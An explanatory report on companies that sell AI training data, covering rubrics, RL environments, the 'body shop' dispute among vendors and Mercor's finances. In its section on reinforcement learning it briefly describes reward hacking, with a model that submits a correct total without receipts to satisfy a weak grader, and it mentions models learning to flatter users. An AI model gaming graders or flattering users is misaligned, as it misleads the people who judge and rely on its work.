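# Data-labelling businesses: labour marketplaces and small expert companies that work with AI agents

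## What training-data companies make and who buys it

Data-labelling businesses sell AI developers the material models learn from and the tests that measure the result. The name dates from when workers mostly labelled pictures. Demand has since moved towards scoring criteria based on professional judgement and simulated offices where models can practise. "Data vendor" is the wider term for any outside company that sells training or evaluation data to AI developers.

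Vendors organise the work in two ways. A labour marketplace recruits contractors, sometimes tens of thousands, assigns them to clients' projects and keeps part of what the client pays. A small expert company employs a few specialists who direct AI agents, and it sells finished data instead of working time. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out several steps in a row. Both kinds of vendor compete for the same customers, mainly the frontier labs, which are the few companies that train the most capable general models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

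### Where the data enters a model

The first stage of building a language model is pre-training, in which software runs an enormous amount of text through the model and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. Developers have historically taken most of this text from the public web for virtually nothing (Kandpal, 2025). Kandpal examines 64 models released between 2016 and 2024 and estimates that the labour behind their training text would have cost ten to a thousand times as much as the training itself. In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue calls the internet a one-time subsidy and warns that the useful public part of it is running out.

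A model that has only been pre-trained can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. 虎嗅网's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, describes the two stages that follow. Mid-training continues pre-training on selected code, mathematics and specialist literature. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour through supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which it makes attempts, receives scores and shifts towards what scored well. Vendors mainly serve post-training. According to the article, money has rushed into this stage because new data shows its effect quickly, whereas pre-training is slow and extremely expensive.

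### One expense report, four products

After a business trip, an employee has to file an expense report from a folder of receipts. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI labs and data startups for the research group Epoch AI, give this task as an example of the office work that labs increasingly want to train on. A vendor could make four different products from it.

The oldest product is the label. For example, a worker draws a box around the total on a scanned receipt and picks "hotel" from a list of categories. A developer can use thousands of these labelled receipts to train a model to read and sort receipts, but not to carry out tasks with them.

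In a preference rating, a chatbot writes two answers to the same question, such as whether an employee can count a client dinner as a business expense. A worker picks the better answer, often adding a sentence on why. The developer trains a second model on many such choices until it can predict which answer people would prefer, then rewards the chatbot for answers that the second model rates highly. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. A choice between two answers is a crude signal because it does not record which quality made the worker prefer one of them. *Feeding the machine*, a feature that The Verge published in December 2025, describes models that pick up tricks such as telling users they have made an excellent point, when the developer wanted them to check facts. Raters also disagree with each other. *AI Is a Lot of Work* (Dzieza, 2023) reports that OpenAI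 researchers training a model to summarise text agreed only 60% of the time on whether a summary was good.

Vendors sell rubrics, which list the criteria for judging a piece of work. An accountant, for example, writes down what a good expense report must do: match the sum of the receipts, convert foreign amounts at the right day's rate, leave out the minibar because company policy excludes it, and flag the taxi ride that has no receipt. An AI model then reads the finished report and marks each criterion. HealthBench, a medical benchmark (a standard set of test questions) released by OpenAI, contains professional rubrics of this kind. In one question, about an unresponsive neighbour, a response earns credit for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and is marked on 16 further criteria. The whole benchmark has nearly 50,000 criteria, which vary by prompt.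 HealthBench is used to test models, but rubrics for training take much the same form. In *Feeding the machine*, people in the data industry say that labs order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for a single training run. Workers told the same reporters that spending ten hours or more on one rubric is not unusual.

The fourth product is a task inside an RL environment, where the model has to file the expense report itself. The vendor builds the environment, an imitation of the company's expense software, and fills it with receipts, a travel policy and perhaps an email from the finance department. The task consists of a prompt, such as "file the expenses for last week's trip to Chicago", and a grader, which inspects the software afterwards to check that exactly one report was submitted, with the right total and charged to the right budget. The grader can be an ordinary program or an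 AI model that applies a rubric. One environment can support hundreds of different tasks.

Brendan Foody, the chief executive of the labour marketplace Mercor, described a real legal example in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*. Lawyers from large firms wrote a scenario based on one of their own projects and outlined the messages, emails and files that would surround it. AI models helped fill in the documents, and Mercor loaded the result into copies of Google's office programs. The model must find the relevant facts among the files to work out one company's maximum liability compared with another's under an oil and petroleum statute. Its answer is scored against a rubric.

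### How reinforcement learning uses a task

The developer's software gives the model the same prompt many times. The model chooses its words and actions partly at random, so the attempts differ. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. In the expense example, a rollout is everything from opening the first receipt to pressing "submit". The grader scores every rollout, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the choices in high-scoring rollouts more likely and those in low-scoring rollouts less likely. The software repeats this over thousands of tasks.

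Methods such as GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which Barber and Denain use as their example, train a model by comparing its rollouts on the same task. Suppose the model files the expense report eight times, and the grader gives two rollouts a 1 and six a 0, for an average of 0.25. The algorithm strengthens the choices that led to the two successes, which are 0.75 above the average, and weakens those that led to the six failures, which are 0.25 below it. (Real implementations usually rescale these numbers.) If all eight rollouts fail, or all eight succeed, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A vendor therefore has to supply tasks that the customer's model completes only some of the time, and these have to get harder as the model improves.

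In this procedure, the vendor supplies a situation and a reliable way to recognise success, and nobody has to show the model a correct expense report. Training therefore depends mostly on the grader, because the algorithm strengthens any behaviour that scores well, including cheating. If the grader checked only the total, a model could enter the right number, attach no receipts and still get full marks, and each update would strengthen the habit. Developers call this reward hacking, and the people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to it as the most important quality in a task.

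Labs also use the same tasks as benchmarks, or collect successful rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning is still the main use. An employee of one environment startup said requests for reinforcement learning outnumbered requests for benchmarks by ten or twenty to one. A startup founder said labs that trail the leaders lean more towards fine-tuning because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to run.

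Mathematics and programming came first because they have built-in checks. A sum is right or wrong, and a program passes or fails its tests. OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 showed how much a model could gain from practice on such problems. A legal brief or a consultant's analysis has no equivalent test, and rubrics are an attempt to create one. Joelle Pineau, chief AI officer of the AI company Cohere, has doubts about this approach. Pineau argues in *Feeding the machine* that reinforcement learning needs a single score and copes badly where several conflicting values have to coexist. A rubric produces a single score only because its author has decided beforehand how much each value counts, so the choice of author matters a great deal.

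### From Mechanical Turk to lawyers

In 2007 the AI researcher Fei-Fei Li, then at Princeton, wanted millions of labelled photographs to train image-recognition systems. Her students would have needed decades to label them, so thousands of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where anyone could do small jobs for pennies, did it instead. The workers needed little skill beyond recognising what was in a picture. The resulting dataset, ImageNet, set off a decade of progress in machine learning.

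Self-driving cars needed more precise labels. Scale AI, founded in 2016, ran a platform called Remotasks, where workers in Kenya and elsewhere drew boxes around stop signs and traffic cones. Anyone could sign up, but they had to complete training courses and pass qualification exams before doing any paid work. Dzieza tried it and found that the instructions for labelling clothes in photographs filled 43 printed pages. A shirt's reflection in a mirror counted as a shirt, and shoes and costumes counted as clothing, but flippers and armour did not. The instructions had grown so long because models need perfectly consistent examples and engineers kept finding cases that nobody had foreseen. Workers had to apply the rules literally, even when their own common sense disagreed.

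The release of ChatGPT in late 2022 created demand for people who could write and judge prose. Some contractors wrote sample answers for models to imitate, and others ranked what the models produced. One worker in Texas spent whole days talking to Sparrow, a Google DeepMind chatbot, choosing the better of two replies and explaining the choice even when both were badly wrong. At first, this work required only fluent language and a defensible opinion. As the chatbots improved, their mistakes became harder to spot, and rating medical advice began to require medical training. Surge AI recruited more selectively than Scale and grew into its main rival in these years.

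In early 2024 Scale asked Mercor, then an automated recruiting agency, for 1,200 software engineers. Mercor soon entered the data business itself, and during 2025 vendors competed to sign up bankers, consultants, physicians and lawyers. The new work requires professional experience and the ability to explain what separates good work from bad, which many capable professionals have never had to do. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on a Chinese news portal, describes a Mercor project on which several hundred people each wrote questions for a chatbot, an ideal answer to each question, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each set took hours. By October 2026 recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

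Foody describes this history as a transition from low-skilled crowdsourcing to expert work. That account favours his company, which sells experts' work, and the change has been less clear-cut. When the project to write ideal answers ended without warning, Mercor offered one of its writers another job, rating chats in which people in Malaysia and Vietnam appeared to be practising their English. Edwin Chen, who runs Surge, says labs still buy the older kinds of data alongside the new.

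### Who pays, and how much

Most of the money comes from about five companies. Developers of general-purpose models supplied about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report by The Information on a financial document. Newer labs such as Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI also buy data, as do companies that adapt models to one trade, such as the legal AI firm Harvey. Hospitals and manufacturers place smaller, more unusual orders. For example, a maker of smart mattresses hired Centaur AI to have more than 50,000 people label snores. The labs also produce some of their data in-house, which saves them the vendor's margin and keeps their training plans secret.

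Chinese labs also buy from American vendors. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk relays a Forbes report of August 2026 that the six largest labs spend about $500 million a year with them. The figure is third-hand at best, since Forbes got it from two data-labelling entrepreneurs who based it on market estimates by executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It also covers all kinds of data, and EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) notes that nobody has given a separate figure for RL environments. 虎嗅网 puts China's core budget for high-end data at no more than two billion yuan, or roughly $300 million, which is hard to reconcile with the Forbes figure unless the two cover different things. Mercor expects enough business in the region to plan an Asian office for 2027, according to Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

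The usual estimate is that labs worldwide spent over $10 billion on data in 2025. It comes from *Feeding the machine*, which attributes it to rough estimates by investors and industry insiders and adds that no good statistics exist. Many of these people stand to gain from a high figure. Hovde (2025), in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, estimates that each leading lab spends roughly $1 billion a year on annotation, or $5 billion for five labs. Vendors' reported revenues also suggest a lower total. Scale reportedly expected about $2 billion for 2025, including its software business. Surge reportedly took in more than $1 billion in 2024, and Mercor's revenue for 2025 was below $614 million. Both approaches account for about half of the $10 billion or less, though growth at Surge, dozens of smaller vendors and the labs' own teams may well make up the rest.

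The only overall estimate for 2026 is lower still, at roughly $7 billion a year across all vendors, excluding the labs' internal work. It comes from willdepue, who gives no source. The two estimates probably count different things, since the market is unlikely to have shrunk. Mercor's monthly revenue in June 2026 corresponded to $2 billion a year, and The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that the company pays its 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion over a full year. By either estimate, the labs together spend much less on data than the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI alone was projected to spend on computing power for research and development in 2026. willdepue expects the gap to narrow and data spending to pass $100 billion a year by 2030, because labs will have to invest in data as they do in computing once they have used up the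 free data on the internet.

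## What "body shop" means and which companies it fits

Competing data-labelling vendors often call each other "body shops" in public, an insult that comes from the software trade. *New Technology and the International Division of Labour* (Heeks, 1989) describes how Western firms sent Indian software companies a list of the staff they needed, and the Indian companies flew the "bodies" out to work at the client's offices. A client could order fifty programmers for a year and send them home afterwards without legal consequences.

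Sending programmers abroad cost clients more than having them work in India. By Heeks's figures, Indian firms undercut American competitors by 50–80% on work done in India, but by only 5–25% when they sent people abroad. Many clients paid the difference because they did not trust an unfamiliar supplier and wanted to see problems early. They usually kept the analysis and design and gave the visiting programmers the coding and testing. A supplier that met its specifications and deadlines could climb what Heeks calls a "trust curve", taking on design as well and eventually the whole project. The original body shop therefore sold labour that the client planned and supervised. Critics in India complained about the loss of skilled people and the low value of the work, and some called it "21st century slavery", but Heeks lists no complaints about bad code.

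The practice grew in the late 1990s, when companies needed thousands of programmers to fix the year-2000 date problem in old software. Xiang Biao's *Global Body Shopping* (2006) describes chains of agents in which small firms recruited workers through partners in India and supplied them to clients and larger vendors. When the rush ended, the agents "benched" programmers, leaving them idle until the next job. The term had become vague by 2011, when Outsourcing Law's *Indian Taxation of "Body Shops" and Onshore-Offshore Model* noted that it had "many different meanings".

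### Edwin Chen's charge

Edwin Chen, the founder of Surge AI, used the term in another sense in interviews in 2025. The podcast 20VC titled the opening chapter of its July episode, *Scaling to $1BN in Revenue with No Funding* (2025), "Everyone Else Is Just a Body Shop". Forbes's profile *The AI Billionaire You've Never Heard Of* (2025) quotes Chen saying of his rivals in September that "they're all body shops". *Feeding the machine* reports that he still thought so of most of them in December.

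His complaint goes back to his years as an engineer at Google, Facebook and Twitter. At Twitter he needed labelled tweets to train a program to recognise whether a message was positive or negative. According to *The Anti-Silicon Valley Playbook*, the Product Tapas newsletter's summary of the July episode, he waited a month while two people hired through Craigslist labelled tweets in a spreadsheet. They did not understand the slang or hashtags, and he could not use their labels.

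Chen argues that rival vendors' data is poor for three reasons. They recruit people, often because of a doctorate on the CV, and pass them on to AI companies, so they are selling people's time. They have no technology to measure what those people produce. Large numbers of workers also cannot make up for a lack of skill.

Mercor, Turing and micro1 started out selling people's time by finding software engineers for other companies, which is close to body shopping in Heeks's sense. Scale AI did not start this way. Customers such as Toyota and Airbnb pay it for data labelled by contractors, an algorithm or both, according to Contrary Research, an investment firm's research arm. Chen nevertheless described Scale as "just pure human body operations" in a conversation that Henry (2025) recounts in *How Edwin Chen Built a $1B+ ARR AI Company in 5 years*. Chen's own launch post, *Surge* (2020), had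 offered customers a "high-quality labeling workforce you can trust".

The claim that rivals do not measure their output is too strong, at least for Scale. The company's *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale* describes an AI reviewer called Archie that checks work for truthfulness, consistency and compliance with instructions, and reports the most common kinds of error. Scale says it uses Archie only once its judgements match those of expert human reviewers, and that it also looks for gaps in datasets whose individual labels are all correct. This is the company's own account, so it shows that Scale does some measurement but does not prove that the data is good.

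Chen, Mercor's Brendan Foody and Garrett Lord, who runs the graduate job site and data vendor Handshake, all say that Scale had quality problems, but they also compete with it. In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive, and other labs moved their orders to rivals, including their three companies.

Stronger evidence of bad labelling comes from GoEmotions, a Google dataset of Reddit comments labelled by emotion. Google had sent the comments to workers in India. Surge relabelled them in 2022 and found 30% of the labels severely wrong, according to Contrary Research. For example, "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite" was labelled "love". Surge had a commercial interest in finding errors, but anyone who knows American sarcasm can see this one. The design of the task was also at fault. Antoine Buteau's *Lessons from Edwin Chen of Surge AI* records Chen's criticism that the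 labellers saw each comment without the name of the forum or the author, information that more careful workers would also have lacked.

Whether a large number of workers can replace skilled ones depends on the task. Chen told Henry that Hemingway would be hardly any better than a ten-year-old at drawing a box around a car, but should write a much better poem about the moon. For simple perceptual jobs, such as labelling snores for a mattress company, a crowd may be what the customer needs. Chen also distrusts credentials. He guesses that half of the computer science graduates from MIT, where he studied, cannot code, and says that some sell their accounts to workers in poorer countries or have a chatbot do the job. His criticism therefore applies as much to vendors that rely on impressive CVs as to those that rely on crowds.

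Even if all three premises were true, the data would be poor only if the customer also failed to check it. The clients in Heeks's study supervised the programmers themselves, but Chen says AI labs have often failed to do the equivalent. He says several labs trained on other vendors' data for six to twelve months while their metrics rose, then discovered that their models were no better or even worse. Product Tapas' summary names none of these labs, so outsiders cannot check his account.

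Chen has a large financial interest in the argument. He owns about 75% of Surge, which charges 1.5 to 10 times as much as its competitors, according to Contrary Research. Customers who believe that cheaper data is worthless will accept that premium more readily. When the July interview appeared, Scale's customers were looking for new suppliers and Surge was in talks to raise up to $1 billion.

### What the competitors say

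Foody, whose company sells access to experts, calls Surge and Scale legacy crowdsourcers. They began that way, but both have since turned to experts, according to *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share*, and Surge advertises Fields Medal-winning mathematicians and Supreme Court litigators. Lord instead complains that rivals spend thousands on recruiters who spam physicists on TikTok, when those physicists already have Handshake accounts.

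Mechanize, a startup that builds RL environments, makes a more thorough criticism. It announced in April 2025 that it aimed at "the full automation of all work". In *Sweatshop data is over*, Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil (2025) use "sweatshop data" to mean simple labelling by low-skilled workers, often for a few dollars an hour. They accept that this was good enough to teach early chatbots and image generators the basics, but argue that current models fail at long tasks, such as managing a large software project, which short labelling jobs cannot teach.

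The essay calls for three changes. Vendors should build interactive software instead of fixed datasets, because a model can keep learning from an environment as it improves. They should draw on deep expertise, much of which specialists have never written down. And they should employ those specialists full time, because a task that represents months of work needs months of continuous attention. The essay's example is an infrastructure engineer, who has to keep systems secure, available and easy to expand. An environment that only checks whether a configuration runs will not teach a model that job.

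Besiroglu and colleagues therefore also reject skilled contractors who work "sporadically without sustained context". Their objection applies to a Fields medallist on Surge's platform or a banker on Mercor's as much as to a low-paid labeller. The argument is plausible for long software tasks, but the essay doesn't compare data from employees with data from contractors. It is also a recruitment advertisement, since it ends by inviting software engineers to apply. Despite the essay's title, vendors still buy plenty of low-paid work.

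However, Surge relies on contractors and now builds environments too. In a June 2026 interview, *What It Will Mean to Be Human When AI Can Do Everything* (Every, 2026), Chen said that training a model on simulated office work, such as updating a revenue forecast from scattered emails and documents, improved its coding a lot, even though the environment contained no coding. He said that a paper would follow. If the result holds up, a company without a large full-time staff of specialists can build environments that teach fairly general skills.

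Scale has mostly responded to its critics by criticising them. Its spokespeople have accused Foody of seeking publicity and mocked Chen for taking so long to raise money. The company is also suing Mercor, alleging that it poached an employee who took clients along. In *Scale and Remotasks*, a more substantial response to press reports about its labelling platform, Scale describes Remotasks as flexible gig work that most people do part-time or to supplement their main income, and says it has its own staff for operations and quality assurance. Outlier, Scale's platform for language-model work, advertises "a community of experts" who decide how much time to commit, which answers the complaint about unskilled labour but confirms the one about sporadic work.

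### Five questions to ask instead

Each of these critics defines bad data production in a way that leaves out his own company. Five questions are more useful for telling the vendors apart: whether the company sells time or a finished product, who designs the work, how the company checks quality, how long workers stay with a problem, and who pays for errors. The table briefly answers three of them and gives the category that best fits each company. Most of the answers come from the companies themselves or from Contrary Research.

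| Company | What customers buy | Known checks on people and work | Time spent on a problem | Closest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remotasks (Scale AI) | Labelled data | Courses and exams before paid work, then staff review | Short tasks, mostly part-time workers | Labour marketplace that sells finished labels |
| Surge | Datasets, feedback and RL environments, at a fee per project | Entry tests, hidden quizzes, manual review, software that tracks each worker | 30 minutes to several hours per task, according to Henry | Labour marketplace that sells finished data |
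| Mercor | Work by vetted professionals, and increasingly RL environments | AI screening of CVs and AI interviews | Hours per item, on projects that can end suddenly | Labour marketplace |
| Turing | Programmers' work for AI training, and RL environments | Interviews and AI matching | Varies with the contract | Labour marketplace |
| Mechanize | RL environments | Left to the specialists who build them | Months, according to its essay | Small expert company |

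The answers for a single company often conflict. Remotasks sold a finished product, so it was not a body shop in the old sense, but its simple tasks and huge workforce are what most people picture when they hear the insult. Contrary Research puts that workforce at 240,000 people in Kenya, the Philippines and Venezuela. Mercor's workers are far more qualified, but the company is closer to a staffing agency. Turing started in 2018 as a way to hire programmers, moved into training data in 2022 when OpenAI asked for help with its coding model Codex, and had a pool of more than three million developers by 2026. It also builds environments, which Mechanize presents as the alternative to contract labour. Of the five companies, only Mechanize has answers that all agree, and most of them come from an essay about how the work ought to be done.

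Vendors have taken over some of the design work from customers. In the Indian software trade, the client wrote the specification. Remotasks workers followed long instructions that engineers kept extending. Foody says Mercor starts a set of consulting rubrics by listing every industry that consultants serve, then every kind of consulting in each industry, then every kind of report. According to Contrary Research, Surge has its experts build one consistent imaginary workplace from their own experience and fill it with tasks, while competitors plan theirs from the top down. Judged by how much of the design they do, all the large marketplaces have moved some way up Heeks's trust curve.

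Who pays for errors is the hardest question to answer from outside, because the contracts are private. In principle, a customer who buys hours pays for the bad ones too, while a vendor that charges for finished data pays for repairs. Chen tells new employees to miss a deadline or turn down a project when they doubt the quality, which would put some of the cost on Surge. The customer probably bears the biggest losses under either kind of contract. If a lab really does lose six months of training to bad data, a refund will not make up for it. Workers can also lose pay. The engineers whom Mercor recruited for Scale in 2024 complained of missed pay, and workers are suing both Scale and Surge over wages.

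### Surge: a small company with a million workers

Whether Surge looks small or large depends on who is counted. Chen said on Lenny's Podcast (*The $1B AI company training ChatGPT, Claude & Gemini*, 2025) that it passed $1 billion in revenue in 2024 with fewer than 100 people. In July 2025, Henry reported 110 employees and 20VC reported 120. In September, Forbes counted 250, including part-time staff and consultants, and put 2024 revenue at $1.2 billion. Scale had four times as many staff and took in $870 million.

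None of these figures includes the people who produce most of the data. Forbes reports more than a million gig workers in over 50 countries. *Meet Edwin Chen, MIT graduate and youngest billionaire* (Nguyen, 2025) attributes that number to Chen himself. The market research firm Sacra, in *Surge AI*, estimates about 50,000 expert contractors and 130 full-time employees. The figures of a million and 50,000 may count different groups, such as everyone who has an account and only those who do specialist work.

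A rough calculation suggests that few of the million workers work regularly. Surge paid around $30 an hour, according to *Feeding the machine*. At that rate, its entire 2024 revenue would have paid for 40 million hours of work, which is 40 hours for each of a million workers or 800 hours for each of 50,000. The real averages must be lower, since Surge also made a profit.

Chen responds to the "body shop" label by saying that Surge measures its workers closely. Surge hires through a subsidiary, Data Annotation, whose applicants take tests that imitate the job. Once they start, the company collects what Chen calls thousands of signals, including their keystrokes, how fast they answer and what reviewers think of their work. It also trains models on their output to see whether the models improve. Chen compares the system to a search engine, which filters out spam and then finds the best pages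 among the rest. Surge's software likewise removes cheats and careless workers, then works out who is good at poetry and who is better at technical documentation.

A common alternative is to give several people the same item and count how often they agree. In Weights & Biases' *The startup powering the data behind AGI*, Chen argues that this fails for complex work such as poetry and mathematics. For example, raters using a checklist will all agree that a poem has eight lines and mentions the moon, but the poem may still be bad.

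Surge has not published data that would let outsiders test how well its system works, so the best independent evidence is what customers do. Google's business with Surge began with one two-hour call and grew to more than $100 million a year. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both cited Surge's benchmarks when they released new models. But the AI company Cohere moved the work in-house in 2023 despite seeing "big lifts" from Surge's data, and OpenAI dropped Surge in 2025 while keeping the vendors Mercor and Invisible. These details, all from Contrary Research, suggest that Surge's data is good enough to win very large contracts, but not so much better that every lab feels it has to buy it.

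Surge is still a labour marketplace. Its largest cost is paying annotators, and it takes on more of them when orders grow. Its small payroll shows how few people it takes to run the marketplace, but is a poor guide to how many it takes to make the data.

### Small, expert-led and agentic are different things

People who contrast body shops with small expert companies tend to conflate three properties, though a vendor can have any one of them without the others. "Small" is about how many people a company needs, "expert-led" is about who decides what good work looks like, and "agentic" is about how much of the production AI agents do.

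Surge was small before it specialised in experts. Within a year of its launch, two or three employees were bringing in at least $10 million a year, according to Henry. Its launch post offered to label images, moderate content and make phone calls to collect information about businesses. Mercor is expert-led but has tens of thousands of contractors. Scale has more than 1,000 employees and a very large contractor workforce, yet Archie comes with AI agents that do part of the checking. The argument in *Sweatshop data is over* is about experts and continuous attention, and it would apply equally if those experts wrote all their code by hand.

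If a team of ten specialists with AI agents produces better tasks than a marketplace, the reason may be that its members know the subject, that they spent three months on one environment, or that the agents let them test many more versions. A large marketplace could copy any of these while staying large, so the team's better results would not by themselves show that small size is an advantage.

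## How a human-labour marketplace works and earns money

A labour marketplace earns the difference between what a customer pays for data and what it pays the people who produce the data. Mercor is the easiest one to study because journalists have seen some of its accounts and it publishes guides for its contractors.

Brendan Foody, Adarsh Hiremath and Surya Midha founded Mercor in January 2023. According to Contrary Research, their first customer paid $500 a week for a software developer, and Mercor kept roughly 30% of that. The founders matched developers in India with American startups by hand, using WhatsApp and spreadsheets, until they built an AI program to interview applicants. Most of Mercor's customers are now AI labs, but the AI program still interviews applicants.

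### From a lab's order to a contractor's pay

Mercor sells in three ways, which Foody described at a Sequoia Capital event. Most customers order a particular kind of task at a fixed price per task. Others, mainly newer labs, buy ready-made datasets that Mercor has produced at its own expense and sells several times. A few hire experts by the hour and manage them themselves, as the legal AI firm Harvey did at first. Hourly hiring is closest to the original business of supplying workers, and Foody says Mercor now does little of it.

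His example of a fixed-price order is legal tasks at $2,000 each, and he says some labs might buy 50,000 tasks a month. Few orders can combine that price and volume, since one such customer would pay $100 million a month and Mercor's entire revenue in June 2026 was about $167 million. Suppose a lab places a smaller order for 1,000 corporate law tasks at $2,000 each, and each task takes ten hours of paid work, including review, at $150 an hour. Mercor then needs 10,000 hours, which 50 lawyers could supply by working 20 hours a week for ten weeks.

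Mercor can look first among people already in its network. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) writes of more than five million experts in the network "getting paid to train frontier AI models". He told the Sequoia audience that the network supplied 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026, or half an hour per member, so few members can be working at any one time. If the roughly 30,000 contractors whom Mercor regularly pays did all of that work, they would average only about six hours a week. Still, a large network saves time because Mercor reuses the results of earlier assessments. A lawyer who has already passed a suitable interview can receive what Mercor calls an "instant offer".

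Mercor advertises for the rest. In one advertisement on Job Bank, the Canadian government's employment site, it asks for at least four years' professional experience and excellent written communication. Applicants upload a CV, take an AI interview and submit a form, which takes 20 to 30 minutes in total. In the interview, they answer an AI voice agent's questions about their CV on camera, including follow-up questions, and they can retake it up to three times. Some roles also require written exercises or a work trial, which is a paid test on material from the project. A short interview can show that someone knows corporate law, but a trial tests more directly whether they can write a rubric.

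A successful applicant receives an offer with an hourly rate, a start date and a weekly cap on hours. According to Mercor's *Project Onboarding*, the applicant then signs the offer letter, an independent contractor's agreement, an agreement on confidentiality and inventions, and a tax form. Next, the applicant goes through an identity check, which requires a government document and a video of the face turning left and right, and a background check, which typically takes one to two weeks. Nobody may log hours until the background check clears, although the Job Bank advertisement promises an immediate start. Staffing a project with new applicants therefore takes weeks, which is still faster than the months that Contrary Research says traditional recruiters need to find specialists.

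On the project, the lawyers install time-tracking software and join a Slack channel. They work under a project lead, follow written guidelines, and report their availability in a weekly survey. They write and review the tasks in a Mercor program called RL Studio. Before a task is finished, Mercor runs it ten times with the model the customer wants to improve and scores each attempt. AI checkers and human reviewers then compare the scores with the answers. If a vague memo has scored higher than a sound one, for example, someone has to rewrite the rubric.

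Mercor has described how it reviews tasks for its own benchmarks, but does not publish the procedure for customers' private orders. For *APEX-Accounting* (2026), three to five experts first tried a few tasks in each simulated company to find contradictions and missing files. An expert reviewed every task and could send it back for revision, and the task then went through an automated check. The project team audited the tasks that failed this check and rechecked roughly 5% of those already approved. Accountants who had never seen the tasks then solved 20 of them from scratch and found fault with 3 of 276 rubric criteria, or 1.1%. The share of faulty tasks is probably higher, because all three criteria came from a single disagreement, which suggests that one task in 20 was faulty.

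An earlier Mercor benchmark, *APEX-Agents* (2026), had more errors. It covers banking, consulting and corporate law. Independent experts solved 96 of its tasks and found a minor problem in 10% of them. The team fixed these and made the same corrections throughout the dataset. Both benchmarks publicly carry Mercor's name, so the company may well run fewer checks on customers' orders.

Mercor reserves separate teams for its most important customers, who own the data those teams produce. The contractors' pay week ends on Friday. Mercor then reviews their time logs and pays them the following Wednesday through the payment companies Stripe or Wise. The schedule on which labs pay Mercor is not public. If they pay monthly, Mercor has to cover several weeks of wages in advance, and the sum grows with every new order.

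In the example, the lab pays $2 million and the lawyers receive $1.5 million, so Mercor keeps 25%. If each task takes twelve hours instead of ten, the lawyers receive $1.8 million and Mercor keeps 10%. At fourteen hours, Mercor loses $100,000. Because it charges per task and pays per hour, Mercor bears the risk that tasks take longer than expected, which a traditional body shop left with the client. The weekly cap and the time tracker therefore help to protect Mercor's margin as well as to calculate pay.

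### Where the money from a $100 invoice goes

Mercor had $614 million in gross revenue in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Revenue for 2025 was therefore about $361 million. 茄子, who summarises the report in Chinese, adds that contractors receive about two thirds of revenue. The gross margin, the share left after the direct cost of producing the data, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026. Mercor expects it to reach 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030. The table applies these percentages to a $100 invoice.

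| | 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 | 2027 (forecast) | 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct costs, chiefly experts' pay | $73 | $67 | $54 | $44 |
| Left for everything else | $27 | $33 | $46 | $56 |

In October 2025 Mercor's experts earned $85 an hour on average, according to Contrary Research. At that rate, the $67 that experts receive from each $100 of customer spending pays for 47 minutes of work, and a full hour costs the customer about $127. The remaining $33 of each $100 has to cover Mercor's own employees, recruitment, software, lawyers and any profit. An extra $6 on each $100 gave the company over a fifth more to spend on these.

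Contrary Research also cites a February 2024 report that Mercor charged customers about 35% more than it paid contractors. That mark-up is equivalent to a margin of about 26%, because if a contractor earns $100 and the customer pays $135, Mercor keeps $35 of the $135. Mercor's gross margin for 2025 was almost exactly the same, so its share of each invoice had probably changed little by then, before it increased in 2026.

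The forecasts depend on a larger change in what Mercor sells. A marketplace that sells hours cannot easily raise its margin from 33% to 56%, because customers can compare its prices with what experts earn, and experts can compare their pay with what rivals offer. It can earn a higher margin by selling copies of a ready-made dataset to several customers. Suppose Mercor spends $67 on experts to make a dataset. If it sells the dataset once for $100, the margin is 33%. If it sells copies to three labs for $50 each, it takes in $150 and the margin rises to 55%. Foody says Mercor has invested hundreds of millions of dollars in such datasets. Mercor risks losing what it paid the experts if the datasets go unsold, or if models improve so quickly that the tasks become too easy.

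Mercor's profits have been small compared with its revenue. It made a profit of $6 million in the first half of 2025, according to Contrary Research. Sacra cites a report that, as of early 2026, Mercor was still taking in more cash than it spent.

### Gross, net and annualised revenue

The $614 million is gross revenue, which includes the money Mercor passed on to contractors. Net revenue, what remained after paying them, was roughly $200 million in the first half of 2026. Foody confirmed in *AI training startup Mercor eyes $10B+ valuation on $450 million run rate* (Temkin, 2025) that Mercor reports the gross figure. He said that audit firms recommend this and that Surge and Scale do the same.

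There is a case for reporting gross revenue, because a vendor that promises finished data and must fix bad data is selling more than an introduction. But gross revenue makes a marketplace hard to compare with a software company, which doesn't have to pay a contractor for each sale. Sacra's *Handshake vs Mercor* likens gross revenue to the total value of goods sold through an online marketplace, most of which goes to the sellers.

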